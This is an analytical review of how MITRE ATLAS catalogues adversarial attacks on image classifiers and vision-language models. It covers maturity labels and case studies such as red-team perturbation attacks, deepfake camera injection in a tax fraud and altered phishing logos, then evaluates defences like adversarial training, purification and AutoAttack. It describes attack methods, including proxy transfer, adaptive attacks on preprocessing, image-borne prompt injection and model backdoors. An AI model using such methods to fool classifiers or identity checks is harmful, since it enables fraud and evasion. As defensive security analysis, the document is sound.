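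ATLAS records tampering with the model under a separate technique, Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000), which MITRE names as the trigger's companion. It covers changing a model's weights directly or through its training. As in the rest of the catalogue, the techniques are separate because the actions are: poisoning the model and altering a picture may happen months apart. During the attack, the platform receives an altered picture in both cases.

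Craft Adversarial Data covers backdoor triggers as well as evasion, which involves no tampering with the model. Anyone using ATLAS to collect evidence on evasion therefore needs to leave out the backdoor cases, and can recognise them by the earlier poisoning step.

### Pictures shown to vision-language models

MITRE marks each entry with the kinds of system it applies to. It marks Craft Adversarial Data, its five sub-techniques and Evade AI Model only as "Predictive AI". That label fits an ordinary classifier, but many services now send images to vision-language models, which are generative AI.

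One way to attack such a model with a picture is to include instructions that the model follows, such as an order to ignore the user's question. In ATLAS, LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) mentions malicious instructions hidden in the pixels of an image, and LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) covers instructions that reach a model through text or multimedia from another source. MITRE marks both as applying to generative and agentic AI.

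The other kind of picture contains no instructions. *Grounding-Driven Attack* altered CIFAR-10 pictures using a public image encoder so that commercial models would name the wrong category. Its method fits Black-Box Transfer and its effect fits Evade AI Model, but the markings exclude generative systems from both. A model instructed to reply with a category name is arguably doing a predictive job, whatever its design. This argument is weaker if the model describes the picture incorrectly in free text.

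MITRE is inconsistent in how it marks the steps of a single attack by type of AI. It marks AI Model Inference API Access, Train Proxy via Replication and Verify Attack as applying to predictive, generative and agentic AI. A defender of a vision-language model who looked only at entries marked for generative AI would find the preparations for a transfer attack, but not the steps of crafting the image or evading the model. That defender would do better to check the predictive entries too.

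### What the maturity labels measure

MITRE uses three labels. A technique is feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is demonstrated if it has been effective in a red-team exercise, in which security staff play the attacker, or in another demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. It is realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

The July 2026 data label both Craft Adversarial Data and Evade AI Model as realized, as did unofficial copies from spring 2026. Of the five ways of crafting adversarial data, only Manual Modification is labelled realized, and the other four are labelled demonstrated. So the labels are evidence that real attackers have altered inputs to fool AI systems, but not that any of them computed a perturbation from a gradient, ran a query attack or transferred a perturbation from a proxy model.

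A technique can be labelled realized even when its sub-techniques are not. Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002), for example, is realized, but all three of its sub-techniques are only demonstrated. The label also does not specify what kind of system was involved. MITRE's examples for Evade AI Model are malware detection, network scanning and biometric authentication, so a realized label on that technique could be based entirely on cases without perturbed photographs.

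ATLAS also labels Adversarial AI Attack Implementations as "realized". The entry includes both research libraries and tools that their makers never intended for attacks on AI. The label could come from one of those tools, so it doesn't establish that criminals use the research libraries.

The label may also understate what attackers do. A platform that discovers an altered picture has only the picture, so it may not be able to tell whether the uploader used a proxy, a stolen model or trial and error. A successful attack may never be discovered. The gap between manual and computed attacks in the labels could therefore reflect what investigators can establish as well as what attackers prefer.

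At least one ATLAS label is clearly too low. MITRE labels Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001), which it added in April 2026, only "feasible". Yet in the same entry MITRE writes that criminals have run extensive campaigns of this kind, and cites a reported scam that allegedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. By MITRE's definition, that should make the technique "realized". A low label in ATLAS is therefore not good evidence that a technique has never been used.

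MITRE labels Extract AI Model as realized and Train Proxy via Replication as demonstrated, although both involve the same act of copying a model. Real attackers have copied models, but MITRE has not classed copying as a realized way of preparing another attack. The copied models may not have been classifiers, because MITRE links large-scale copying to commercial resellers of AI access, whose services include the most advanced general-purpose ones.

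The labels also don't include a success rate. A single incident is enough for a technique to be labelled "realized", and a technique that fails most of the time can still be labelled "demonstrated". Readers need to look at the incidents and exercises behind a label to judge how informative it is for image classifiers.

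## What the ATLAS case studies show

The ATLAS case studies contain the evidence behind the maturity labels. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026) classifies each case as an incident or an exercise, the latter usually run by researchers or security staff. The table lists seven cases that involve, or may involve, image models.

| Case | Type | Attacker and target | What reached the model | Outside source listed |
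|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge model, 2020 | Exercise | Microsoft's Azure Red Team; a new Microsoft product | A picture with changes too small to notice | None |
| Azure service, 2020 | Exercise | Microsoft's AI Red Team; an internal service | Adversarial data of an unnamed kind | None |
| Face identification, 2020 | Exercise | MITRE's AI Red Team; a commercial service | A printed patch | None |
| Camera hijack, from 2018 | Incident | Two people in China; a tax office's face recognition | A video made from a victim's photograph | Newspaper article |
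| Phishing logos, 2022 | Incident | Unknown; a commercial phishing detector | Logos altered by hand | Research paper |
| Deepfake injection, 2024 | Exercise | iProov's red team; a mobile face check | A live face-swapped video | None |
| ProKYC, 2024 | Incident | A criminal group selling a fraud tool; identity checks | A deepfake selfie video | Company reports and an incident database |

### Three exercises from 2020

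The first three cases have been in the catalogue since October 2020. In the edge exercise, Microsoft's Azure Red Team attacked a new product for running AI "at the edge", meaning on a device near the source of the data rather than in a data centre. The team gathered information about the model, obtained the public base model and sent queries to the public version. It then built a program that kept altering a picture until the model gave wrong answers. The altered picture fooled the target, although people could not notice the changes.

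Of the seven cases, this one is closest to the attacks in the research literature, but it isn't clear which model the team queried. If the program searched on the public model and the team then gave the finished picture to the product, the attack was a transfer from a proxy model, like that of an uploader who downloads a public classifier. MITRE files the step under Black-Box Optimization, which would be right if the team had queried the product itself. MITRE gives no success rate, so the method could have worked every time or only once after a thousand failures. It also doesn't give the number of pictures or queries or the budget, or say whether the team wanted a particular wrong label.

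In the Azure exercise, Microsoft's AI Red Team set out to disrupt an internal service. After some reconnaissance, the team entered the network through a valid account, then found and copied out the model file and training data. With full knowledge of the model, it computed adversarial data offline, checked the data against the live service through an exposed API, and replayed it. According to MITRE, the team "accomplished their goals".

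MITRE doesn't say whether the inputs in the Azure case were images, text or rows of numbers, so the case is not evidence about image classifiers. It is a useful comparison because it shows how an outsider might get white-box access. The first four of its eight steps are reconnaissance, a login, a search for files and a theft, which could all happen in an ordinary break-in.

An attacker may not need to break in if the model is part of an app. In 2025, researchers at Skyld recovered image-analysis and photo-editing models from the Google Photos app for Android. Some were stored without encryption, and the researchers captured others after the app had decrypted them. MITRE's summary of the exercise doesn't mention altered pictures, so it covers only the access that a white-box attack needs.

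MITRE's AI Red Team attacked a commercial face-identification service. The team used a valid account to access the service's inference API and queried it to learn which people the model could identify. It then collected open-source data, trained a proxy model and used it to compute a patch, applying expectation over transformation so that the pattern would still work when the view changed. The team printed the patch and placed it in the physical environment, which caused the service to make the misidentifications the team wanted.

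This is a targeted physical attack on a commercial product, which is difficult to carry out. Yet MITRE reports none of the details that a physical test needs, such as the number of people, the distance, the lighting or the size of the patch. It also mentions no control with a plain patch of the same size. Such a control matters because randomly coloured glasses were sometimes enough to dodge Face++ in the tests by Sharif's group.

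MITRE files the computation under White-Box Optimization, although the team had white-box access only to its own proxy. Black-Box Transfer fits better by the catalogue's definitions. Anyone looking up Black-Box Transfer to see whether it works on images would miss this exercise, and perhaps the edge exercise too.

Two ATLAS case studies describe attacks on services that process text. Researchers at Berkeley trained copies of commercial translation services on the services' own output. They then used the copies to compute inputs that made Google Translate and Systran change chosen words or drop sentences. Researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in message headers. They trained a copy of the filter on those scores and used it to write emails that the filter let through. Both exercises follow almost the same steps as the uploader's attack,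 from copying the target to evading it, but neither provides a success rate for images.

In all three of the 2020 exercises, a founder of ATLAS carried out the attack. This is no reason to doubt that the attacks happened, but the case studies list no outside source, so readers can't check how well the attacks worked or repeat them.

### Replacing the camera's picture

The camera-hijack case has the largest reported loss. Two people in China bought identity details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market and used them to register accounts with a tax system. They also bought modified phones, customised versions of Android and a virtual camera, an app that feeds a prepared video to other software as if it came from the phone's camera. Another program turned the photographs into videos with effects such as blinking eyes. The Shanghai tax office's face-recognition service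 accepted the videos, and the pair sent invoices from a shell company to supposed clients. According to MITRE, the scheme started in 2018 and brought in $77 million.

iProov, a company that sells face verification, ran a similar attack as an exercise in 2024. Its target was a mobile face check of the kind that banks use to verify new customers. These "know your customer" (KYC) checks often include a liveness test, which is meant to establish that a real person is in front of the camera. As SecurityBrief UK reports, the team collected identity data and face images of its targets online and made live face-swapped videos with Faceswap, a desktop application. It streamed the result to a phone and used a virtual camera to replace the real feed. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* explains that this bypasses the physical camera entirely.

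The app accepted the researchers as the victim. MITRE doesn't name the service or give the number of attempts. iProov has a commercial interest in the result. According to Mobile ID World, the company presents its inclusion in ATLAS as recognition that remote checks face more than "classic presentation attacks", in which somebody holds a picture or mask up to the camera.

Nobody computed a small perturbation in either case, and MITRE lists no step under Craft Adversarial Data for either. As with deepfakes in general, the system erred by accepting the video as live, not by misidentifying the face.

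Even so, both cases count as uses of Evade AI Model, and other descriptions of the tax fraud go further. In a 2023 fact sheet, MITRE attributes the losses to "an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system". AVID (2023), an open database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the case under "Adversarial Example". MITRE's wording is defensible if it only means an attack by an adversary, but readers who know the research will probably think of something like the altered panda. AVID's category is misleading unless "adversarial example" covers any fake picture. The $77 million is also the proceeds of the whole fraud, and getting past the face check was one of its eight steps.

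The fraud also helps explain why MITRE rates Adversarial AI Attack Implementations as realized, since MITRE files the program that animated the photographs under that technique. MITRE also files a code-rewriting tool there, which somebody used in another incident to make ransomware variants, though neither program is a library for computing perturbations.

### Altered logos on phishing pages

The phishing case is closer to an adversarial example, because attackers altered pictures that image classifiers then classified. A phishing page imitates a real company's website to collect passwords. The detector combined the outputs of several image classifiers into one score. One classifier compared a page's appearance with known brands, and another looked for login forms. The detector's logs contained pages whose makers had apparently changed the logos to stop the classifiers from recognising them.

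In the count of methods that MITRE reproduces, the most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 times), blurring the logo (23) and cropping it (20). Others included stretching the logo (11), adding background patterns (8) and masking (3). All are manual changes that a person can see. They fooled the classifier that detects imitated brands, but other parts of the detector flagged the pages, so the attack failed overall.

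The data come from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). A cybersecurity company let the researchers examine pages on which its phishing detector had been uncertain, about 9,000 of them in July 2022 alone. These pages lay close to the decision boundary and needed a person to classify them. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and the researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest.

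That selection limits what we can infer from the data about computed attacks. An attacker who can compute a perturbation has reason to push the picture well past the boundary, as Biggio and Roli recommend, so that the detector classifies the page as harmless with high confidence and the page would not appear among the uncertain cases. The sample is good evidence that attackers alter pictures by hand but weak evidence that they do nothing else. Intent is also uncertain, since a blurry logo may be deliberate or just a poor copy.

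### Whether adversarial examples have been seen in the wild

Whether the incidents support this claim depends on the definition of an adversarial example. If it is any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, the altered logos qualify, and criminals have used adversarial examples against a commercial image classifier. If it must be a small perturbation computed against a model, none of the three incidents in the table qualifies. The computed attacks on images in the table are exercises.

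MITRE also uses the label "incident" for case studies that don't record anyone fooling a classifier. It lists ProKYC, a tool that makes fake identity documents and deepfake videos, as an incident because security researchers at Cato found criminals selling it. But MITRE introduces the steps as a description of how a bad actor "could use" the tool, so they don't document a particular fraud. Another incident concerns Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that left a code repository open to anyone who registered. A security researcher got in and found credentials and video samples. MITRE adds that somebody with access to the training data could have caused misclassifications, but it reports no altered pictures or misclassifications.

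Steps in exercises can be hypothetical as well. Researchers at Trend Micro found AI models that outsiders could overwrite because the online storage holding them was badly configured. MITRE lists Evade AI Model as the last step in this case because a tampered model "may misclassify inputs". In a case about 54 Android apps, researchers evaded image models, but they used a backdoor they had built into them. A count of cases that list Evade AI Model would include all of these along with the edge exercise.

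### The argument that real attackers don't need gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers study an attacker who is rare in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples or by computing gradients. They ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." They presented their search result in February 2023, so it does not cover later years.

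Much of their case rests on the effort an attack takes. An attacker will choose the easiest method that works, and a defender will deal with the most likely threats first. Researchers usually measure effort in queries, which leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team needed 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject. A criminal who wanted to start quickly might prefer the third-place team's attack, despite the extra queries.

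Another part of the argument is that attackers face whole systems, not single models. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and deep learning works best on the few events that reach the bottom layer. The system bases its verdict on several layers and doesn't return it immediately, so attackers don't get the quick answers that query attacks need. In the phishing detector case, the altered logos also fooled one classifier, but the attack still failed.

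Research rarely reflects these conditions. Apruzzese and colleagues went through 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They classed 88 as adversarial machine learning. Of those, 78 considered only deep learning, and just three gave a cost in money.

Practitioners had shown limited concern. When Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations in 2020, 25 said that they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. This suggests that they were poorly prepared, but it is not evidence that they had been attacked. At a research seminar in July 2022, Grosse presented a large survey of practitioners, which Apruzzese and colleagues take to mean that practitioners did not see the problems in the research literature as pressing. Several participants from industry said at the seminar that "real attackers guess". Practitioners may be unconcerned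 because they have experienced few attacks, but they would also report few if they had no means of detecting them.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for systems that detect network intrusions. It argues that real attackers can't see such a detector's gradients and that outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query it, so the most practical attacks are simple blind changes that need neither gradients nor queries. It cites Apruzzese for the absence of gradient attacks, so it is not a second, independent search for them. Its argument applies only partly to images, because an attacker can change most pixels freely, while features of network traffic depend heavily on one another. Anyone can also download an image classifier to use as a proxy.

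### Whether small budgets match real threats

An attacker who can compute gradients may still have no reason to keep the perturbation small. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argue that few real threats fit the small norm budgets that most papers use. They don't object to studying such budgets as mathematics, but they hold that anyone who studies a set of rules in the name of security must give at least one convincing example of a system and an attacker to which those rules apply. They call a rough outline of such an example the "bare minimum". They also want researchers to favour situations that occur in the real world, while leaving room for future threats.

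The ATLAS cases mostly support the view that attackers don't need changes too small for people to notice. The victim of a phishing page won't compare its logo with the original pixel by pixel, so a cropped or restyled logo is good enough to convince them. The tax fraudsters had to fool a machine, so it didn't matter whether a person could tell their video from an earlier one. A patch for a face-identification camera can be visible if nobody is watching or if it looks like decoration. Only the edge exercise involved changes that people can't notice, and MITRE doesn't explain why someone attacking that product would need them.

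The uploader is only a partial exception, because the banned picture must stay recognisable but can look grainy, tinted or badly compressed. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) reached a similar conclusion from the defender's side. It says that it is unclear how the standard threat model applies to vision models in use, and notes that attackers have other methods besides adversarial examples.

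### Replies to the sceptics

The usual reply is that a test should measure the worst case, whatever attackers do today. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) states that defences have to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Gradients are also just an efficient way to find weaknesses, so a slower attacker could find the same adversarial example that PGD finds in seconds.

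This reply answers Apruzzese's objection better than Gilmer's. It justifies giving the tester gradients that a criminal may not have, but it doesn't justify limiting the tester to small changes to the image, because an attacker can ignore that limit and do worse than the test allows.

Attackers can also run an automated search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) discusses the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients and suggests that they could use fuzzing, which means trying many random changes and keeping the best. The paper assumes that such an attacker would otherwise follow the same strategy as the paper's gradient attack. Square Attack shows that random search can work very well on image classifiers that return scores. So even if real attackers don't compute gradients, they may still automate their attacks instead of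 editing pictures by hand. The edge exercise was an automated search, but MITRE doesn't say whether it used gradients.

Under-reporting is also a problem for the sceptics. MITRE asks organisations to report attacks, but a company that does so admits a weakness and may help the next attacker. The known incidents came to light because the tax fraud involved a large sum of money and the phishing pages were in a log that people reviewed. A banned picture that passes a filter leaves neither kind of trace, so the absence of reports doesn't prove safety. But possible under-reporting isn't evidence that the attacks are happening, and it would hide simple evasions as well as computed ones.

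Better tools could change the balance of costs that Apruzzese's argument depends on. If an attacker spends F to set up a method and then c on each attempt, and each attempt works with probability p, the average cost of each of n successes is

F/n + c/p

Suppose that editing a picture by hand needs no set-up, costs $1 in time and works once in ten attempts, which makes $10 per success. A computed attack costs 10 cents per attempt and works half the time, or 20 cents per success, but takes $5,000 of expert work to set up. It becomes cheaper only after about 510 successes. If somebody packages the method so that set-up costs $50, it is cheaper from the sixth success on. (The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the computed attack is cheap to repeat.)

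Attacks on face checks have already become somewhat easier to carry out. The tax fraudsters needed modified phones and customised software, while iProov's team used a virtual-camera app that runs on ordinary Android phones. ProKYC sells the whole process to people who need not understand it, but it uses deepfakes rather than perturbations. Free libraries for computing perturbations have existed for years, so the price of the software is probably not the main obstacle. An attacker also has to know that a perturbation will transfer to a model they can't inspect, and the failure of the stickers on commercial cars suggests that this is uncertain.

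### Relying on documented attacks

In December 2025 the technology company Cisco criticised ATLAS for relying on documented attacks. The concern is that such a catalogue will lag behind attackers and omit attacks that victims don't disclose. Two cases show this lag. The phishing pages in Apruzzese's study date from July 2022, and the researchers published their paper that December, but MITRE did not add the case until September 2025. Cato reported on ProKYC in October 2024, and MITRE added the case in November 2025. A security team that waited for a case study before testing its filter could have been years late.

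There are still good reasons for the policy. A security team can't test for every possible attack, and a record of what people have actually done helps it decide where to start. The policy also lets readers check the case studies. They can see that the tax fraud involved no perturbation only because MITRE published the steps.

The policy is also less strict than the criticism implies. ATLAS includes techniques that have worked only in research, under the label "feasible", so an attack can enter the catalogue long before a criminal uses it. ATLAS can't include an attack that nobody has described anywhere, because its maintainers would have to guess.

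For image classifiers, thin documentation is the more serious weakness. A defender can't tell from the records of the edge and face-identification cases whether the attack worked once or every time. Each record would be far more useful if it said how many attempts the team made, how many succeeded, how large the perturbation was, and how often the model failed on unaltered pictures. MITRE's own team must have had at least some of these figures for the face-identification exercise, and could have published them without identifying the commercial service.

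## Defences and how well they hold

ATLAS lists mitigations as well as attacks, and links each mitigation to the techniques it should hinder. MITRE revised the seven mitigations in the table in July 2026. Unofficial copies such as PromptRiskDB still show the older names.

| Current name | Older name | What the defender does |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI Model Hardening (AML.M0003) | Model Hardening | Trains the classifier to withstand adversarial examples |
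| Predictive AI Input Restoration (AML.M0010) | Input Restoration | Cleans each picture before classifying it |
| Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection (AML.M0015) | Adversarial Input Detection | Looks for altered pictures and suspicious queries |
| Predictive AI Ensembles (AML.M0006) | Use Ensemble Methods | Combines several different classifiers |
| Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate (AML.M0004) | Restrict Number of AI Model Queries | Caps the requests each user can send |
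| Predictive AI Output Obfuscation (AML.M0002) | Passive AI Output Obfuscation | Hides or rounds the scores |
| Predictive AI Multi-Sensor Fusion (AML.M0009) | Use Multi-Modal Sensors | Checks one sensor against another |

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is a form of hardening, adversarial training. Szegedy's and Goodfellow's groups had both trained networks on adversarial examples, but Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as a single min-max problem in 2017:

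minimise over θ: E[ max J(x + δ, y; θ) ], with the maximum taken over all δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training data. The attacker solves the inner problem by looking for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The developer solves the outer one by looking for weights that keep even this worst loss low. In practice, training repeats four steps:

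1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Run PGD on each picture, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures with their correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

In the last step, the developer treats each perturbation as fixed, although it would change if the weights did. Danskin's theorem justifies this under suitable conditions, because the slope of the maximum loss with respect to the weights then equals the slope at the perturbation that attains it. But PGD only approximates the maximum, so the training loss may be lower than the true worst case. If the attack is too weak, the network can learn to resist that attack without becoming robust, as Mądry's group found with one-step examples.

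Adversarial training with K steps of PGD computes K + 1 gradients each time it uses a picture, compared with one in ordinary training. The four robust ImageNet classifiers in the study by Reznik and colleagues were trained with K = 3, so each use of a picture took about four times as much computation. Three of them were each trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures 300 times, which comes to about 1.5 billion gradient calculations per classifier.

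### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Robustness can also reduce clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered pictures. In the earlier example, a classifier could use two equally informative measurements. The first averages 1 or −1 depending on the class, and the second averages only 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.1 can move the second one's average to zero and make it useless, so the most robust classifier ignores it.

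| Classifier | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both measurements | 92% | 74% |
| Uses only the first | 84% | 82% |

Robustness papers usually report a defended model's clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy of an ordinary model for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 adversarially trained models. In the table, the gap to the same architecture covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found an exact match.

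| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to same architecture | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 points | −12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −4.0 points | −7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 points | −29.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points | −17.9 points |

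The comparison with the same architecture is the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs or much more training data. On ImageNet, this estimate may still be too low because Bunzel used accuracies from the original training recipes for many of the ordinary models, although improved recipes exist. Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy, since one robust ImageNet model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points.

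A business may find error rates easier to interpret. The most robust CIFAR-10 model for the L∞ budget classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the best ordinary model classifies 99.5% correctly. Their error rates are therefore 6.4% and 0.5%, so the robust model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking it. A platform using it would accept this higher error rate on all harmless uploads in exchange for protection against an attack that might be rare.

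### Restoring the picture

Input restoration tries to remove the perturbation without changing the classifier. MITRE's examples include denoising, compression, random transformations and feature squeezing, which reduces the detail in an image, for instance by rounding its values to fewer levels. In Kurakin's tests, JPEG compression made many of the adversarial examples that his group had created with repeated steps ineffective. The group had computed those examples without allowing for compression, so the tests don't show how well it works against an attacker who does.

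Suppose the platform in the linear example rounds every pixel to one of 16 evenly spaced levels before filtering the picture. Most tiny changes to a pixel have no effect on its rounded value, so the gradient with respect to the uploaded picture is zero almost everywhere. An ordinary PGD attack has no direction to follow and fails.

Rounding hides the gradient, but the uploader can ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient, then shift each pixel by 0.01 as before. The levels are 1/15 apart, so if the pixel values are evenly spread, about 15% of the 10,000 pixels cross into the next level, and each changes the score by 0.01/15. Together these 1,500 pixels lower the score by 1, the same as without the rounding, so the defence doesn't make the filter any harder to fool.

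### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that many published defences obscured the gradients attackers use, which made them seem stronger than they were. Some used steps such as rounding that have no useful derivative. Others changed the picture at random, so that a gradient computed for one set of changes was a poor guide to the next. In others, the gradient passed through so many calculations that it vanished or became enormous. In *AUTO-ART* (2026), a literature review that also presents his own testing software, Talluri reports that the three researchers broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference.

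They broke these defences by adapting the attack to each one. An attacker can replace a step that has no useful derivative with a smooth approximation, and can average the gradient over many random changes, as Athalye's group had done for printed objects. If T is the restoration step, including any randomness, the attacker should solve

maximise E[ J(T(x + δ), y) ] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A test that leaves out T measures only how well the defence handles an attacker who doesn't know about it. Such attackers may exist, but the defence fails once someone finds out how it works.

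In its restoration entry, MITRE asks defenders to test against attackers who "account for the preprocessing operation". Its hardening entry has no such warning and still lists defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016, as a robustness technique. A defender who chose that method would get very little protection against a competent attacker.

Adversarial training can mislead attackers too. TRADES, a widely used variant, separates accuracy from stability:

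minimise E[ J(x, y) + β · max D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

where D measures how much the network's output changes and β sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy. According to Talluri, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that some combinations of β, batch size and learning rate produce networks that only appear robust, because their gradients lead the attack astray. The name of a training method is therefore not enough to establish that a particular network is robust.

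### Purification by diffusion models

A more elaborate form of restoration uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures. The defender adds noise to the uploaded picture to drown out the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. The result should resemble the picture before the attacker changed it.

Early tests of this defence gave good results, but Talluri describes two later studies that contradict them. In 2025, Kassis and colleagues found that earlier testers had computed the gradient through the diffusion model incorrectly and had taken too few random samples. With both errors corrected, the defence's robustness collapsed, even when the defender purified each picture several times and took a majority vote. Xiao and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion.

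The number of samples matters because purification gives a different result each time. Suppose an altered picture gets through on 10% of attempts. A test that tries it once will usually count it as blocked. An uploader who can submit it 20 times has a chance of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

of getting it through at least once. The platform could prevent this by remembering its first decision on each file, but the uploader could then change a few pixels between attempts. Talluri recommends testing such defences with at least 50 random draws per picture.

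### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adapting an attack to every new defence takes expert work, and researchers who test their own defences have little incentive to do it well. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, from 2020, provides a standard minimum. It combines four attacks that need no tuning:

| Part | How it searches |
|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that shrinks when progress stalls |
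| APGD-DLR | The same search with a loss that ignores the overall scale of the scores |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary |
| Square Attack | Random search that uses only the scores |

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier gets it right under all four. The DLR loss, short for "difference of logits ratio", is

−(f_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

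and is positive when the label is wrong. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so a defence can't hide behind very large scores as defensive distillation did.

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models. Talluri reports that robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had claimed in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Bunzel drew on, applies AutoAttack to every model so readers can compare them at the same budget. It also records each model's architecture and whether the developers used extra training data.

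Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is still an upper bound, because a stronger attack can only lower it. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. AutoAttack's standard settings are also a poor substitute for an adapted attack when the defence is random or includes a restoration step. Not all of the leaderboard's entries are independent successes. In February 2025, Reznik and colleagues reviewed the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models and set aside seven because they were the same as, or closely related to, two of the classifiers already being tested.

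Language models might eventually adapt attacks to particular defences. In a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, the best AI agent broke 75% of defences that the researchers had simplified into exercises, but only 13% of those in their original research code. The models tested are now out of date, so current ones may do considerably better.

### Current robust accuracies

The CIFAR-10 model in the table is the most robust of Bunzel's 98 for that budget. The ImageNet models are the four that Reznik and colleagues selected for high robustness. All budgets are in L∞.

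| Classifier | Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 71.0% | 42.2% |

The ImageNet figures come from a random sample of 1,000 pictures, so each figure has a margin of error of about three points and the order of the top two is uncertain. The two largest networks did best, but their training also differed from ResNet-101's, so size may not be the only reason. The four classifiers scored 1.6 to 4.3 points higher against 100 steps of PGD alone than against AutoAttack, a much smaller gap than for the defences with misleading gradients.

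Defences have improved since 2017, when Mądry's CIFAR-10 network scored 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD at the same budget. The best model in Bunzel's data, which runs to 2024, scores almost 30 points higher under a harder test. The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has also narrowed. But a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures are still misclassified after changes that people hardly notice. If failures are independent, an attacker with ten different pictures, any of which would do, has about a 94% chance that at least one is vulnerable. Reznik's group also showed that high robust accuracy doesn't make a classifier categorise pictures as people do.

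### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training prepares a network for perturbations measured in one norm and limited to one budget, and it can make the network weaker against perturbations measured in another norm. A linear filter that relies on 100 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, gives the banned picture a score of 0.5, the same as the platform's original linear filter.

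| Distance to the boundary | 10,000 weights of size 0.01 | 100 weights of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1 | 50 | 5 |

The second filter is ten times more robust than the first when measured by L∞, but ten times weaker when measured by L1, because an uploader can get past it by changing about five pixels from one extreme to the other. A developer who trained and tested only with L∞ would choose the second filter and miss this weakness.

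Neither of the usual perturbation budgets for CIFAR-10 contains the other. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by 0.5, which is 16 times the L∞ budget of 8/255. That L∞ budget allows a change whose L2 length is more than three times 0.5. Resistance to attacks under one norm therefore doesn't guarantee resistance under the other. Mądry's digit classifier, for example, resisted L∞ attacks but not the L2 version of Square Attack.

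In experiments on leading CIFAR-10 models, Talluri found a 23.5-point gap between average accuracy across several norms and worst-case accuracy. He also cites a larger study in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging combination. This result depends on the maximum attack strength, since every classifier fails if the changes are large enough. But the worst-case result is still a better guide than an average for someone facing an attacker who can choose the attack.

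### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance can change the label. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues showed can certify L2 robustness. The defender classifies many copies of the picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. The noise added to each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

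Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The label can't change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

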